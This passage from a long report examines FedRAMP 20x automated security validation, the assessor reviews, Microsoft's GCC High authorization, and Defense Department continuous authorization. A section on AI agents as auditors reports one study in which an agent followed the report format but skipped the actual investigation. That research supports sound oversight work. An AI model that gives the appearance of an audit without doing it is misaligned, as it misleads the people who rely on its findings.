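The administrator check is different because it reads every account in its data and applies the same logic each time. If it can detect a fault, it does so on the next run, so p is 1. But suppose an engineer once created a local administrator account on a single server, protected by a password, and the central login service has no record of it. The account never appears in the data, so p is 0. The formula grows without limit as p approaches 0, which means the check never finds this account, however often it runs.

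Averages can hide this. Suppose there are 100 lasting faults, and the provider's rules can detect 80 of them. At Class C, the checks find those 80 within 3 days and miss the other 20. Checking hourly would find the 80 sooner but still miss the 20. An assessor who logs in to a few servers once a year and looks around might find some of the 20. To reduce the number of faults the checks miss, somebody has to write new rules or give the existing ones better data. One indicator on FedRAMP's list helps with the data by requiring providers to generate inventories automatically from authoritative sources, though an inventory built only from the central login service would still miss the local account.

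Periodic checks can miss short-lived faults. If an administrator turns off the login rule for one hour and then restores it, a check that runs every 3 days has a 1 in 72 chance of falling within that hour. A log that records every change as it happens would show the change, and FedRAMP also has an indicator for logging and monitoring changes.

### The pilots

FedRAMP tested the indicators on volunteers before writing them into its rules. Phase One ran from April to September 2025 at the Low level. Participants had to make a first attempt at automating the validation of all the indicators, have an outside assessor check their approach, and show FedRAMP how they did it (FedRAMP, 2025). FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 (Archive)* says that any cloud-native software service could take part without an agency sponsor. "Cloud-native" means built from a cloud host's own services, which helps automation because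 the host's software can already list the resources and their settings.

FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap* reports 26 complete submissions, 13 of which its staff reviewed during the phase. FedRAMP granted an initial 12 pilot authorizations and continued with the rest later. The quality ranged from extremely high to "terribly confusing", as one would expect without a prescribed method. FedRAMP concluded that indicators could show a service's security in near real time while improving confidence and overall security. The pilot supports the claim about timing, but the claim about improvement is an impression, because the recap doesn't compare participants' security before and after. The participants also weren't typical. The largest group of submissions came from makers of compliance software, who had the skills and a commercial reason to make automation work.

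In *Automating the RMF*, Teuscher (2025) describes leading several Phase One submissions after working as a security engineer for a vendor of FedRAMP compliance software. Teuscher counts 51 validations in the Phase One indicators and says that one or two full-time engineers handled the process and the submission, with help from AI tools and material from previous audits. By comparison, a Rev5 security plan often runs to 800 or 1,000 pages or more. FedRAMP's stated goal at the time was to automate validation of over 80% of requirements, but Teuscher doesn't report what share the submissions reached.

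Some of the study's most useful advice is about design. Teuscher's team wanted an environment made up only of containers, which are packaged programs that run without a separate operating system for the team to maintain. The team's vulnerability scanner normally needed an ordinary server, but they found a way to run it in a container, so they didn't have to secure and check an operating system just for that tool. Teuscher also argues that a provider shouldn't fear reporting an indicator as only partly met, since the aim is an accurate picture of risk.

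The study describes one participant's experience, without a comparison group or cost figures. It cites FedRAMP's website as of June 2025, about a month before the first pilot authorizations, and gives no outcome for the submissions it describes. Its staffing figure is best read as what a well-prepared team can manage, because earlier audits probably helped a lot. Teuscher calls reusing evidence from those audits extremely successful, while FedRAMP found that no participant wanted to reuse existing assessments such as SOC 2, a common commercial security audit. These accounts are compatible because a company can feed old evidence into new checks without asking FedRAMP to accept the old auditor's conclusions.

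Phase Two ran from November 2025 to March 2026 at the Moderate level and was more selective. FedRAMP admitted only services that had passed Phase One, AI services with priority status, and a few other kinds of product it considered critical, including compliance software (FedRAMP, 2026). AWS reports that participants this time had to automate the validation of at least 70% of the indicators. That meant automating at least 43 of the 61 and validating up to 18 by other means. The threshold counts every indicator equally, so a provider could meet it with the 43 that were easiest to automate. FedRAMP received 14 qualifying submissions and granted an initial 8 authorizations.

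The lessons FedRAMP published are mostly about making the checks understandable. Reviews went faster when a provider clearly defined what counted as a failure, briefly explained what each piece of evidence was for, and had the assessor read the code behind the checks. Showing results over time also gave users more confidence. Assessors liked working closely with providers but were unsure how deeply to test. The program rules among the indicators confused participants, which helps explain why FedRAMP removed those ten in May.

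The path then opened to ordinary applicants, starting with Class A in August 2026. Will (2026) reports in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* that, as of November 3, Perplexity, an AI search company, had become the first to earn a Class C certification under the full 2026 rules. Seven services held the entry-level Class A. Another 12 had pilot certifications at Class B, and about 14 had pilot certifications at Class C, including OpenAI's ChatGPT. No service yet had a full Class B or any Class D certification under 20x, although nearly 100 products had started the process, including products from Anthropic and Cisco.

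Totals quoted for 20x can include both pilot and full certifications, and only eight of those that Will lists were full. FedRAMP (2026) began marking the difference in its public marketplace only on October 21. FedRAMP says agencies already use the pilot services widely but admits it lacks the data to show this. Perplexity's service will not have a full year of daily results as a certified product until autumn 2027, which limits what is known about how well the checks hold up over time.

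## Assessing the checks: independent assessors and what they can see

A provider on the 20x path writes its own checks, chooses the data they read and defines what counts as a failure. If the service passes every check for a year, it may be secure or the checks may be weak, and the daily figures look the same either way. FedRAMP relies on an independent assessor to determine which is the case.

### Testing the provider's tests

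On the older Rev5 path, assessors work through a compendium that prescribes how to interview staff, run tests and examine evidence for each control. *FedRAMP 20x Decoded* (2026), by Schellman, an assessment firm with over 200 authorizations in its portfolio, reports that assessors under 20x now review the provider's scripts and code live instead of requesting a package of evidence in advance. Most providers have automated only part of their checking, so the assessor also has to explain in writing where the automation stops and whether its results are accurate.

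FedRAMP's *Persistent Validation and Assessment*, the rules for the second pilot, required assessors to test the effectiveness, completeness and integrity of the checking process itself, whether software or people did the checking. The administrator check from the previous section, for example, is effective if it fails whenever an administrator can log in with a weak method. It is complete if it reads every administrator account, including local ones that the central login service has no record of. It has integrity if nobody can edit the account list before the rule is applied to it, or replace a failed result with a pass.

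FedRAMP now advises assessors to trace important checks from end to end. They start with the resources in scope and the source of the data, then follow how software collects and transforms the data and what code or human decision produces the result. They also ask what counts as failure, how the provider responds to one, and whether the final report preserves the result and its context. A green status can hide missing accounts or a manual step that nobody carried out. Assessors should also interpret a red status carefully, because a check that reports a real weakness is working properly.

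Assessors also have to examine the security measures themselves, not just the checks. FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026), part of the final rules, gives the example of a firewall. In this document, unlike in the security decision record, verification only means confirming that the documented firewall rules are in place, while validation means confirming that they actually block traffic.

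### Which pilot rules survived

The pilot rules were unusually strict about evidence. A screenshot shows one setting on one machine at one moment, and the provider chooses all three. FedRAMP therefore barred assessors from relying on screenshots, configuration dumps or other static output, except to judge the process that generated them. The draft Consolidated Rules for 2026 still contained this rule in May 2026, but the final version in June was looser.

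| Pilot rule for assessors | May 2026 draft | Final rules, June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Do not rely on static output | Kept | Only a note: don't "simply review documentation or screenshots" |
| Test the effectiveness, completeness and integrity of the checking processes | Kept | No separate rule; assessors must confirm that measures match their description and work |
| Test whether the checks cover all listed resources | Kept | No separate rule; providers may use representative samples if they explain them |
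| Combine measurements with expert judgment, and document which applies where | Kept | No such requirement; assessors "should" question the provider's engineers and do independent research |
| Give no overall recommendation | Assessor summarizes the results, FedRAMP decides | Same, and FedRAMP's guidance rules out recommendations |

The loss is smaller than it appears from the table. Under FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026*, assessors must test every applicable rule in each assessment. Those rules include the minimum checking frequencies, so an assessor can't ignore the checking process. At Classes B, C and D, a 20x provider must have all its Key Security Indicators assessed at least once a year. On Rev5, assessors may still spread the assessment of some controls over three years.

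But an assessor who wants to finish quickly can interpret a note more generously than a prohibition. Assessors in the second pilot had already complained that they didn't know how deeply to test, and the final rules leave more of that decision to them. FedRAMP acknowledges that adding hundreds of rules expands the assessment considerably, but expects most to be quick and simple to assess.

The older practice continues alongside the new one. If an agency sponsors a service on the legacy Rev5 path, its authorizing official can still ask for screenshots, a traditional assessment report and a full recommendation. The provider then has to satisfy both the agency and FedRAMP.

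### Who decides what

The provider decides how to secure its service and how to measure the result. The assessor tests those choices and reports failures and disputes. The provider includes the findings in its certification package without changing their meaning. FedRAMP decides whether to certify the service. Each agency's authorizing official then decides whether to accept the risk of using it.

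The agency's duty to presume the shared assessment adequate is also in section 3613 of title 44 of the U.S. Code. The agency remains responsible for complying with federal security law, and its head can still find a demonstrable need for additional requirements. Under FedRAMP (2026), an agency may ask a provider to clarify its package, but it may likewise demand extra material only if the agency's head or a delegate finds a demonstrable need and notifies FedRAMP.

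An adequate assessment can describe an unsafe service, so the agency still has to read it. The May draft (FedRAMP, 2026) would have required agencies to review each regular report that providers issue after certification, but the final rules only recommend this.

The General Services Administration told ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, that FedRAMP's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to give agencies enough information to decide. ProPublica found that agencies often lack the staff for a thorough review. A service can therefore pass through every stage without anyone making a well-informed judgment that it is secure enough.

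### The GCC High case

Something similar happened with Microsoft's Government Community Cloud High (GCC High), a suite of Office 365 services for sensitive government data. In March 2026, ProPublica published an account of the suite's approval, drawing on internal FedRAMP memos, emails and meeting minutes, and on interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors.

After an outside assessor examined GCC High, the Justice Department approved it in early 2020 and soon deployed it. FedRAMP received the package that April. Its reviewers asked for data flow diagrams, which show how data travels between servers and where it is encrypted along the way. Microsoft said producing them for every service would be too challenging, so the reviewers suggested starting with the email service, Exchange Online. Months later, Microsoft sent a white paper on its encryption strategy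 that left out where data is encrypted and decrypted in transit. FedRAMP then supplied a template, but the diagrams it got back still lacked the detail that the reviewers said Amazon and Google routinely provided, and the review never moved beyond Exchange.

John Bergin, Microsoft's liaison with FedRAMP, told ProPublica that something was always missing because FedRAMP had no standard for the drawings. People familiar with the technology pointed to the decades-old code underneath the services, and two people who had worked on Microsoft's government cloud said its own engineers had struggled to map the architecture. These explanations could both be true, but the second is more worrying.

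The assessors apparently had the same trouble. FedRAMP encouraged assessment firms to tell it in confidence about problems they were unwilling to raise with clients or put in official reports. According to a former reviewer, Coalfire and Kratos, which replaced it as Microsoft's assessor, both did so in 2020. Both said it was "difficult to impossible" to get the information they needed for a proper assessment. Kratos nevertheless recommended GCC High. The firm denies that it would ever sign off on a product it couldn't fully vet and says Microsoft submitted all the required diagrams. Coalfire declined to respond. The account of these private conversations comes from one unnamed person, but written records support the main events that followed.

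In October 2023, Brian Conrad, FedRAMP's interim director, ended the review. He wrote to Microsoft that staff had spent 480 hours on it and held 18 "technical deep dive" sessions, yet still lacked the diagrams. Microsoft would have to start again if it wanted an authorization. The 480 hours average about 11 a month over the three and a half years since April 2020, so most of the delay was probably waiting.

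Microsoft sought the Justice Department's support. At a meeting that December, Bergin argued that FedRAMP should essentially accept the findings of the department and the assessor. Melinda Rogers, the Justice official who had approved GCC High in 2020, agreed and criticized FedRAMP's work. (Microsoft hired Rogers in 2025 and says there was no connection.) In the summer of 2024, a new FedRAMP director restarted the review with a new team, which set the diagrams aside and examined other evidence. The team got through only Exchange Online and Teams. It found fundamental problems, including in scanning for vulnerabilities and fixing them on time, and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture".

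FedRAMP authorized GCC High anyway, on December 26, 2024. The team explained in its summary, "Not issuing an authorization would impact multiple agencies that are already using GCC-H." FedRAMP attached conditions for continued oversight and a cover report warning agencies of unknown risks.

Microsoft told ProPublica that it had supplied comprehensive documentation, had never received the 2024 findings and had met FedRAMP's conditions. In *Built on Trust*, a public reply, Microsoft vice president Lorimer (2026) called the reporting flawed and the government's review "comprehensive and exhaustive". Lorimer described the long exchanges and the remaining items on the repair list as normal for a service that large, but did not address the missing diagrams or the reviewers' lack of confidence. The GSA said it had since strengthened FedRAMP's oversight, but did not answer written questions about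 GCC High.

ProPublica reports no breach that resulted from the gaps in the review. The Chinese hackers who stole officials' emails in 2023 broke into GCC, a cheaper product that FedRAMP had already authorized. But Microsoft had used engineers based in China to service GCC High, and it acknowledges that the security plan it gave the Justice Department didn't mention foreign engineers. Microsoft says it told Justice officials about the arrangement before 2020, but a Justice employee said that officials learned of it from an earlier ProPublica investigation.

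### Assessors paid by the company they assess

If the former reviewer is right, two assessment firms knew they couldn't see enough of GCC High and told the government only in private. The company that hired and paid them had an interest in a favorable report. The GSA denies that this creates an inherent conflict of interest for professional auditors and says auditors should report such problems as formal findings. FedRAMP's request for confidential feedback suggests it didn't expect them to always do so.

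The 2026 rules include requirements that address other threats to independence but don't change who chooses or pays the assessor. FedRAMP (2026) requires assessors to keep their accreditation, submit findings that are "not influenced by provider demands" and wait two years after advising on a service before they assess it. A firm that loses its recognition twice can't regain it. Firms must also complete at least two assessments every two years, down from the three FedRAMP had proposed. FedRAMP aimed this rule at companies that seek recognition without intending to do assessments.

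According to FedRAMP's *Updating to 2026 Rules*, the program stopped using the term "third-party assessment organization" because the law now directs FedRAMP itself to carry out assessments and makes outside firms optional. In the second pilot, FedRAMP offered to assess some prioritized services directly, including certain AI services. The final rules call this option "extremely rare". FedRAMP has roughly two dozen employees and an annual budget of $10 million, so it could hardly assess every provider itself.

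Automation would have helped a little, because a failed check stays in the provider's data unless somebody removes it, while an assessor can leave a doubt out of a report. Bergin's argument that FedRAMP should accept its auditors' answers would also have been weaker under rules that prevent auditors from recommending approval. The final rules give assessors a formal place for their doubts by requiring them to include areas of dispute in their summary, but they hand that summary to the provider, who is also their client.

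The missing diagrams are a harder problem. A program can easily test whether every connection on a list uses encryption, but somebody has to produce the list, and Microsoft couldn't or wouldn't provide that level of detail. If the provider allowed access to recorded network traffic, an assessor might find connections missing from a list by comparing the two. GCC High might not have fitted the 20x path anyway. Schellman says 20x mainly suits software on the large commercial clouds and doesn't yet offer a clear route for legacy architecture.

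### Too widely used to refuse

Better evidence would have helped less with the other fault. FedRAMP knew enough to stop the review in October 2023, so a dashboard full of failed checks would have added little to what the reviewers already knew. By the time FedRAMP made its final decision, GCC High had spread to other agencies and to defense contractors such as Boeing, and refusal would have disrupted all of them.

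Timing mattered more. On the agency path, FedRAMP reviews a service after an agency has approved it and started using it. If FedRAMP had required working checks within the first few months, it could have refused GCC High while the service had far fewer users. The 20x path doesn't require an agency sponsor, which removes part of the problem because FedRAMP can finish its review before any agency depends on the product.

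Provisional use can still create the same pressure. FedRAMP advises agencies to authorize a service with an entry-level Class A certification for no more than 12 months, unless the provider is actively seeking a higher class. A similar limit would not have stopped the spread of GCC High, because Microsoft was seeking full authorization throughout. A firmer limit would end the agency's permission on a fixed date unless the review had succeeded. For that limit to be credible, agencies would need a replacement ready.

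AI products could become entrenched in the same way. In the ProPublica article *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI*, Dudley (2026) compares recent federal deals for AI tools at "government-friendly pricing" with the "free" security upgrade that Microsoft offered the government after a series of cyberattacks. Low prices encourage agencies to adopt a product quickly, and the more agencies use it, the harder it is for a reviewer to reject it.

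### AI agents as auditors

Reading a provider's code and testing hundreds of rules takes a lot of skilled work. Researchers are trying to hand some of it to AI agents (language models that use tools and carry out several steps on their own), but the agents need testing too.

*Probabilistic Agents in Deterministic Audits* (2026) tested a group of AI agents on audits under IT-Grundschutz, the German security standard, using an expert-reviewed dataset about a fictional company. The agents were excellent at extracting information about the company's systems, which could save auditors much of the work of building an inventory. They were not accurate enough at checking those systems against the standard, and they had trouble with its strict inheritance rules, under which, for example, a server inherits the protection needs of the applications it runs. The paper recommends using such agents as an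 "intelligent pre-processor" and leaving compliance decisions to people. It attributes the errors to the probabilistic nature of language models, but this seems too pessimistic about the inheritance rules, since an agent could use an ordinary program to apply them.

A human auditor needs to be able to check an agent's evidence even when the agent is right. *EAIR* (2026) had auditor agents examine step-by-step records of other agents' work. It counted a finding as traceable only if every piece of evidence pointed to a real step, referred consistently to the links between steps and quoted the record exactly. Under strict reporting rules, 98.8% of findings from GPT-5.6 Sol met this test, as did 97.6% from DeepSeek V4 Pro and 95.9% from Kimi K2.6. Without the rules, GPT-5.6 Sol produced 87 findings averaging more than ten quotations each, but only 42 (48.3%) were traceable. The reporting rules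 therefore affected traceability far more than the choice of model did.

A finding can be traceable and still wrong, and an agent can follow the format without investigating properly. In *EAIR*, the structured reports revealed one case where an agent had skipped the investigation. GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro reached identical decisions on 44 records with planted problems. Their agreement is only weak reassurance about real audits, because two models can miss the same problem.

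Test results for an agent can also go out of date without anyone noticing. *Continuous Assurance of Agentic Security Auditors for Software Delivery Decision Gates* (Lupo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a company can replace the model behind an unchanged product name. The auditing tool keeps returning findings, but the earlier tests were run on a different model. Lupo and colleagues built a system that ties each test result to the exact configuration that produced it. If the model changes, the system discards the old results and returns "inconclusive" until it has suitable new evidence. The organization's policy then determines whether to block the software change under review or allow it as a recorded exception.

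The experiment used 80 stored runs of RepoAudit, an AI tool that looks for bugs in code, using two older OpenAI models. After a policy change, the system updated one verdict in about a millisecond and 1,000 verdicts in 1.62 seconds. This shows that the bookkeeping can keep pace with software development, but the experiment did not measure how many bugs RepoAudit finds.

Practitioners in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) had similar concerns after trying AI helpers for red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. They wanted to know whether the agent that proposed attacks knew current techniques, whether its ideas were becoming repetitive, and how reliable the agent that detected failures was. The paper recommends recording the version of every auditing agent and prompt, and evaluating them periodically alongside the system under audit. An assessor could evaluate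 an agent by planting known faults and counting how many it finds, but would have to repeat the test whenever the model changed, which could easily happen several times between two annual FedRAMP assessments.

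## Granting an approval that does not expire: continuous authorization in US defense

A FedRAMP assessor normally returns once a year, but some military software teams release several versions a day, too many to assess each one in the traditional way. The Defense Department instead approves a team, its tools and its release process, then lets the resulting versions run without separate approval. It calls this continuous authorization to operate (cATO).

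### From one Air Force team to a department-wide memo

The idea came from Kessel Run, a software factory the Air Force launched in 2017. A software factory is a group of people with shared tools that automate much of building, testing and releasing software. On April 18, 2018, Lauren Knausenberger, an Air Force authorizing official, signed a memo giving Kessel Run an ongoing authorization. Bryon Kroger, who led the team, coined the term cATO for it. Kroger later founded Rise8, a company that works on the same problem, so the history in Rise8's *cATO Manifesto* (2023) reflects the founder's view.

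According to Rise8, Kessel Run could produce a complete, up-to-date authorization package for every release, even when releases were only hours apart. This version of continuous authorization kept the paperwork, but software generated it as fast as the team changed the product. The first two applications, Raven and Marauder, ran on a classified military network.

Other teams then obtained cATOs, and Rise8 claims that many got the benefit without doing the work. It calls their approvals "Shadow ATOs", after shadow IT, the software staff use without telling their IT department. Rise8 argues that some had moved so far from the Risk Management Framework that they no longer complied with federal law. It names no programs, so the charge is hard to check. But the department's own review, *The State of DevSecOps* (Department of Defense, 2025), also describes the early arrangements as inconsistent.

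In February 2022, David McKeown, the department's senior information security officer, set common conditions in a memo, the Department of Defense's *Continuous Authorization To Operate (cATO)*. An authorizing official who wants a cATO for a system has to demonstrate three things:

- Continuous monitoring: the system's owner monitors every control, automatically and close to real time where feasible, and by hand on a slower schedule elsewhere.
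- Active cyber defense: the defenders can deploy countermeasures against an attacker in or near real time. Scanning for vulnerabilities and patching them does not meet this standard.
- A secure software supply chain: the team builds its software on an approved platform that follows an approved design for DevSecOps. That term means that developers, security staff and operators work together and automate security tests from the start.

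The authorizing official and the chief information security officer (CISO) of the service or agency present the evidence for a cATO to the CISO of the whole department, who decides whether to grant it. The cATO has no expiration date and lasts as long as the system maintains the required risk posture. The ordinary ATO stays in place, and the cATO changes only the requirements for renewing it.

### Approving the process instead of the version

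An official who grants an ordinary ATO accepts the risk of a system roughly as the assessor found it, while one who grants a cATO accepts in advance the risk of any version that a particular process produces within agreed limits.

Suppose the official and the team agree that no release may contain a known vulnerability above a certain severity. Each new version goes through a pipeline, a series of automated steps that build and test the software. If the version meets the limit, it goes live under the existing approval. Otherwise, it is held until someone fixes the vulnerability or the official accepts the risk. The official therefore makes the main judgment when setting the limit and deciding whether to trust the people and tools that apply it.

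This makes a weakness in the process more serious. An assessor who overlooks a flaw misjudges one system, but if the pipeline's scanner can't detect a certain kind of flaw, every version with that flaw passes. An approval of this kind has to cover much more than the software, and the Department of Defense's 2024 *DevSecOps Continuous Authority to Operate Evaluation Criteria* require an assessment of the platform, the processes and the people.

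The criteria allow a factory to run its software inside its own approved environment, as the Air Force software factory Platform One does with its Party Bus service. They also allow it to send software to an environment with a separate ATO. The Forge, for example, builds software for Navy ships, each of which has its own ATO. The factory then needs an agreement with whoever runs that environment for delivering software and getting results back. The ship's approval is still required even if the factory has a cATO.

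### What an applicant has to show

Before applying, a factory must have a valid ATO, have reached the monitoring step of the Risk Management Framework, and have no findings rated "High" or "Very High". MeriTalk reported that on April 11, 2024, the department released an implementation guide explaining the practices and the assessment procedure. A trained assessment team writes a plan, examines evidence that people follow the practices, interviews them, and scores the results.

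The application still contains many documents, including the security plan, the risk assessment, the signed ATO, the POA&M, and plans for handling incidents and recovering from disasters. The applicant must also supply a diagram of the system's boundary that shows data flows and external connections. Asking for this diagram at the start seems wise after FedRAMP's experience with GCC High.

The applicant must demonstrate a working dashboard that combines results from logs, tests and monitoring, and alerts security staff when necessary. The authorizing official must have real-time access to the results in a format both sides have agreed on. The monitoring plan sets how often each control is checked, which can range from every second for an automated check to once a year for a manual one. The plan also includes metrics for whether people carry out the security policy, whether the policy works,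 and how security events affect the mission.

McKeown's memo called for all controls to feed the dashboard. Under the criteria, the applicant has to show which ones do, which is probably more realistic. A dashboard can show the date of the last training session but little about what anyone learned. It is also unclear how often a busy authorizing official would look at it, and the criteria leave the first response to an alert to people other than the official.

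Next, the applicant describes what closes and opens each control gate, a checkpoint where the pipeline can stop a version. The applicant then demonstrates each gate, either in a test environment or with screenshots of its output. Screenshots are the weaker option, and FedRAMP's second pilot was stricter about them.

A qualified third party must also try to break into both the development and operational environments "within 90 days" and once a year after that. The criteria do not specify when the 90 days begin.

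The requirements for people are unusually detailed. The factory has to show that it gives staff only the access they need and separates duties between them. This protects the pipeline, since someone who could change both the software and its tests could get almost anything through. The team also has to rehearse what to do when a gate closes, and document how it trains new members and removes the access of those who leave.

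### The gates a new version passes

The criteria leave the design of the gates largely to the applicant. The Army filled in the details in December 2024, when its chief information officer (CIO), Leonel Garciga, signed *Army Development, Security, and Operations Pipeline Certification* (2024). A certified pipeline must do the following with a new version.

| Stage | Required steps |
| --- | --- |
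| Before the build | Check the integrity of outside components; support tests of individual pieces of code; scan the source code for security flaws and for passwords left in it |
| Build | Build software intended for live use on a certified platform |
| After the build | List all components in a "software bill of materials"; check them for known vulnerabilities and signs of tampering; scan for malware; test running services as an attacker would; compare the configuration with the required settings |
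| Release | Provide for review by a control assessor; enforce the thresholds; link the version to its configuration and test evidence |
| Deployment | Make every running application traceable to its authorization |

A human control assessor still reviews changes that affect security, and the team has to explain in writing how it will limit the harm from any unresolved finding. A version can go live with known flaws, as a system can under an ordinary ATO.

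An authorizing official can adjust the thresholds to suit the mission or delegate this to the program's own security manager. Delegation means the official doesn't have to handle every exception, but it lets someone inside the program set the thresholds that the program's releases must meet. This creates a conflict of interest, though a milder one than if the system's owner were also its authorizing official.

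The U.S. Army policy recommends some safeguards without requiring them. It encourages reproducible builds, in which the same source code always produces the same program, so a different result can reveal a compromised build machine. It also encourages manual penetration testing and threat modeling, a systematic study of how someone might attack the system. These are among the few steps in the policy that could catch a type of attack nobody had written a scan for.

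### Losing the approval

A cATO can end if monitoring or an outside assessment finds poor security, the department's tolerance for risk changes, or poor security practice leads to an incident. Under the 2024 criteria, the process usually starts with an alert. The organization that defends the network investigates with the control assessor and fixes what it can. If the problem exceeds the agreed thresholds, either may start a review of the cATO, and the CISO decides whether to revoke it.

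According to the 2022 memo, a system can lose its cATO temporarily without losing its ATO, although the criteria require the previous authorizing official to approve the return to the original ATO. The software can then keep running, but the team can no longer release updates under the continuous arrangement. This makes the threat of revocation more believable, because a CISO can revoke a cATO without taking a working system away from anyone. By contrast, FedRAMP authorized GCC High partly because refusing would have disrupted the agencies that used it.

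One weakness of the fallback is that the original ATO may describe a system that no longer exists if the team has shipped several hundred versions since the assessor's last full review. The criteria require applicants to update their documents in response to monitoring, which should help. Kessel Run's practice of regenerating the whole package with each release would largely solve the problem.

### What the record shows

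No count of defense cATOs seems to be public. In March 2025, three years after the memo, the department was still waiting for its services and agencies to nominate the first factories, or "pathfinders", under the 2024 criteria. *The State of DevSecOps* is a little inconsistent, because it also mentions that several programs had been submitted and the CIO's office had reviewed several candidates. Its chapter on cATO reports no approval under the 2024 criteria. Programs with older cATOs kept them in the meantime.

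The department has more than 50 software factories. For the report, it interviewed over 75 people from 19 software organizations and from testing organizations. The report gives several figures on release speed, but none isolates the effect of a cATO.

| Reported result | Where the figure comes from | Why it says little about cATO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One application received 13 updates in nine months | A success story from Naval Sea Systems Command | No earlier release rate for comparison |
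| Some features and fixes took 24 to 48 hours | The same command | Applies to a research and testing environment |
| About 75% of 78 programs deliver software in under six months | The department's own data on a faster purchasing route | Programs can use this route without a cATO |
| Almost half of the major programs using modern methods deliver in under four months | The Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress | Measures modern development in general |

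The first figure works out to one update every three weeks. That is far less frequent than several releases a day, though it may be a great improvement for naval software. Only the last figure comes from an outside auditor.

The report also claims, without giving numbers, that programs with older cATOs are more secure and spot attacks on their software supply chain faster than traditional programs. Organizations don't have to submit metrics on whether their cATO works, although the department suggests some good ones, such as the average time from finding a vulnerability to installing the patch. It also proposes comparing security outcomes for systems with a cATO against those for all systems, and notes that much of the data should already be in issue trackers. I think this comparison would be more useful than another collection of success stories, though it would need care, because the best-run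 programs are the most likely to qualify for a cATO.

Adoption in the Army has been slow too. In December 2024, the U.S. Army's *Army Transition to Continuous Authority to Operate* (2024) set the conditions for a cATO: an existing ATO, certified platforms and pipelines, and continuous monitoring with automated, pre-approved responses to attacks. A companion policy gave software with an existing ATO until its next renewal or 365 days, whichever came later, to move to a certified platform (U.S. Army, 2024). A program that had just received a three-year ATO could wait until late 2027. In April 2026, Federal News Network's *DoD Modernization Exchange 2026* (2026) described the Army as still testing its cATO process and almost ready to put it into production.

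Many of the obstacles are organizational. *The State of DevSecOps* reports that authorizing officials, security teams and developers often don't work together closely enough for a cATO assessment. One person told its researchers, "I go super-fast up till test and compliance." Chaillan, the former Air Force software chief, complained to FedTech that teams from different agencies refused to partner, but he was more optimistic about cATO's prospects after the 2022 memo and the 2025 report.

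### Disagreement over what counts as a cATO

Rise8, whose founder coined the term "continuous authorization to operate" (cATO), wants to retire it. The NIST guide to the Risk Management Framework has no authorization type by that name, and organizations have used it for very different arrangements. Rise8 complains that cATOs after Kessel Run's came to depend on political favor and on designs that required certain technologies, even though the framework is neutral about technology. It welcomes the Defense Department's 2022 memo as an attempt to fix these problems, but argues that the memo misses how to apply the framework to continuous releases and that the department did not consult the people who had made continuous authorization work.

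The memo addresses part of this criticism. It keeps the ATO and the monitoring of all controls, so a cATO that meets its conditions can't simply bypass the framework. It still requires an approved design, but teams can submit new ones for evaluation. On consultation, the department reports that it later worked with community partners to evaluate cATO environments, but it doesn't name them. Rise8 has a commercial interest in its own method, but its complaint about the name is still partly justified. The 2022 memo requires the department's CISO to grant each cATO, while the U.S. Army policy reserves the decision for the Army's CIO and doesn't mention the department's CISO.

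Rise8's *Ongoing Authorization* recommends that the authorizing official meet the team every quarter, look at new applications, penetration tests and other results, and formally renew the authorization. This is close to the scheduled reviews in NIST's 2014 guidance. Rise8's alternative differs most from the Defense Department's version in what happens when nobody acts. The department's approval continues until somebody moves to revoke it, so a cATO stays in place even if the official ignores the dashboard for a year. Under Rise8's approach, the official would have missed four renewals by then, which would be hard to overlook. A quarterly meeting takes up busy people's time, but that seems a small burden for a safeguard on an approval without an end date.

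### The months before an approval

In *Outpaced*, Carroll criticizes the months it takes to get a first ATO, which continuous authorization does little to shorten. Carroll finds that the 2024 criteria did not make that first approval easier to get, and that other reforms have barely changed the early steps.

This is partly because an authorizing official may take the blame for a breach but faces no penalty for a delay, so asking for another document is always the safer choice. Programs respond by "shopping" for an official who has time and seems less demanding. The Air Force alone has had more than two dozen authorizing officials, with different procedures.

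A defender of the department's approach could reply that newcomers can design their applications to run on an approved platform such as Platform One, which can automatically satisfy more than 80% of the required controls. Carroll accepts this but points out that much commercial software wasn't built for such platforms. The drone swarm in *Outpaced* also has to run on equipment in the field, where the platform's cloud services may not be available. Approved platforms therefore help most with software that was already fairly easy to approve.

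Congress has started to address the incentives. Section 1521 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 requires department-wide time limits for authorizations, appeals when they stall, written reasons for delays and regular reports to Congress. Carroll considers it the only reform that changes who is accountable for a delay. The reports could also provide data on approval times, which nobody has now. Under time limits, an official may sign without reading, so Congress would need to review the quality of decisions as well as their speed.

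### One service accepting another's approval

Military systems often need several ATOs because the Army, Navy and Air Force each have their own authorizing officials. Reciprocity means that one organization accepts another's security assessment instead of repeating it. In May 2024, the deputy secretary of defense made reciprocity the default unless the security risk was too great, and told services to take unresolved disputes to the department's CIO.

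Carroll finds three reasons why it still often fails. Officials want different controls and documents for similar systems, a receiving official can't easily tell whether an assessment made for one unit's use applies to another's, and nobody gains much by accepting someone else's work. Access to the packages is so restricted that officials and vendors sometimes don't know a reusable one exists, and then a right to appeal is of little use. The drone example ends in what Carroll calls "replication with extra steps", because the Army official examines the Air Force package and declines to approve the system, and the manager builds a second package instead of waiting for the appeal.

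A cATO could make reciprocity harder in one respect. An official who accepts another organization's ordinary ATO can read an assessment of a particular version, but accepting a cATO also means trusting that organization's thresholds and staff for future versions. Sharing the dashboard and gate results would help if both sides interpret them the same way.

Carroll proposes that any military ATO should be valid across all the services for certain classes of system, and that AI agents should continuously attack those systems to test whether they remain secure. The most sensitive systems, such as nuclear command and control, would be excluded. The Defense Innovation Board, an advisory group, had gone further and suggested removing all compliance requirements before authorization. Carroll rejects this because no financial penalty can undo the loss of sensitive data from a system that nobody assessed.

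### The 2025 construct and what followed

In September 2025, the department, by then also called the Department of War, announced a Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct. Katie Arrington, its acting CIO, had promised earlier that year to blow up the Risk Management Framework. The Department of War (2025) criticized the old framework as too reliant on static checklists and manual work. The new construct has five phases: design, build, test, onboard and operations. In the onboard phase, a system connects to automated monitoring as it goes into use. In the operations phase, dashboards and alerts support a rapid response to attacks.

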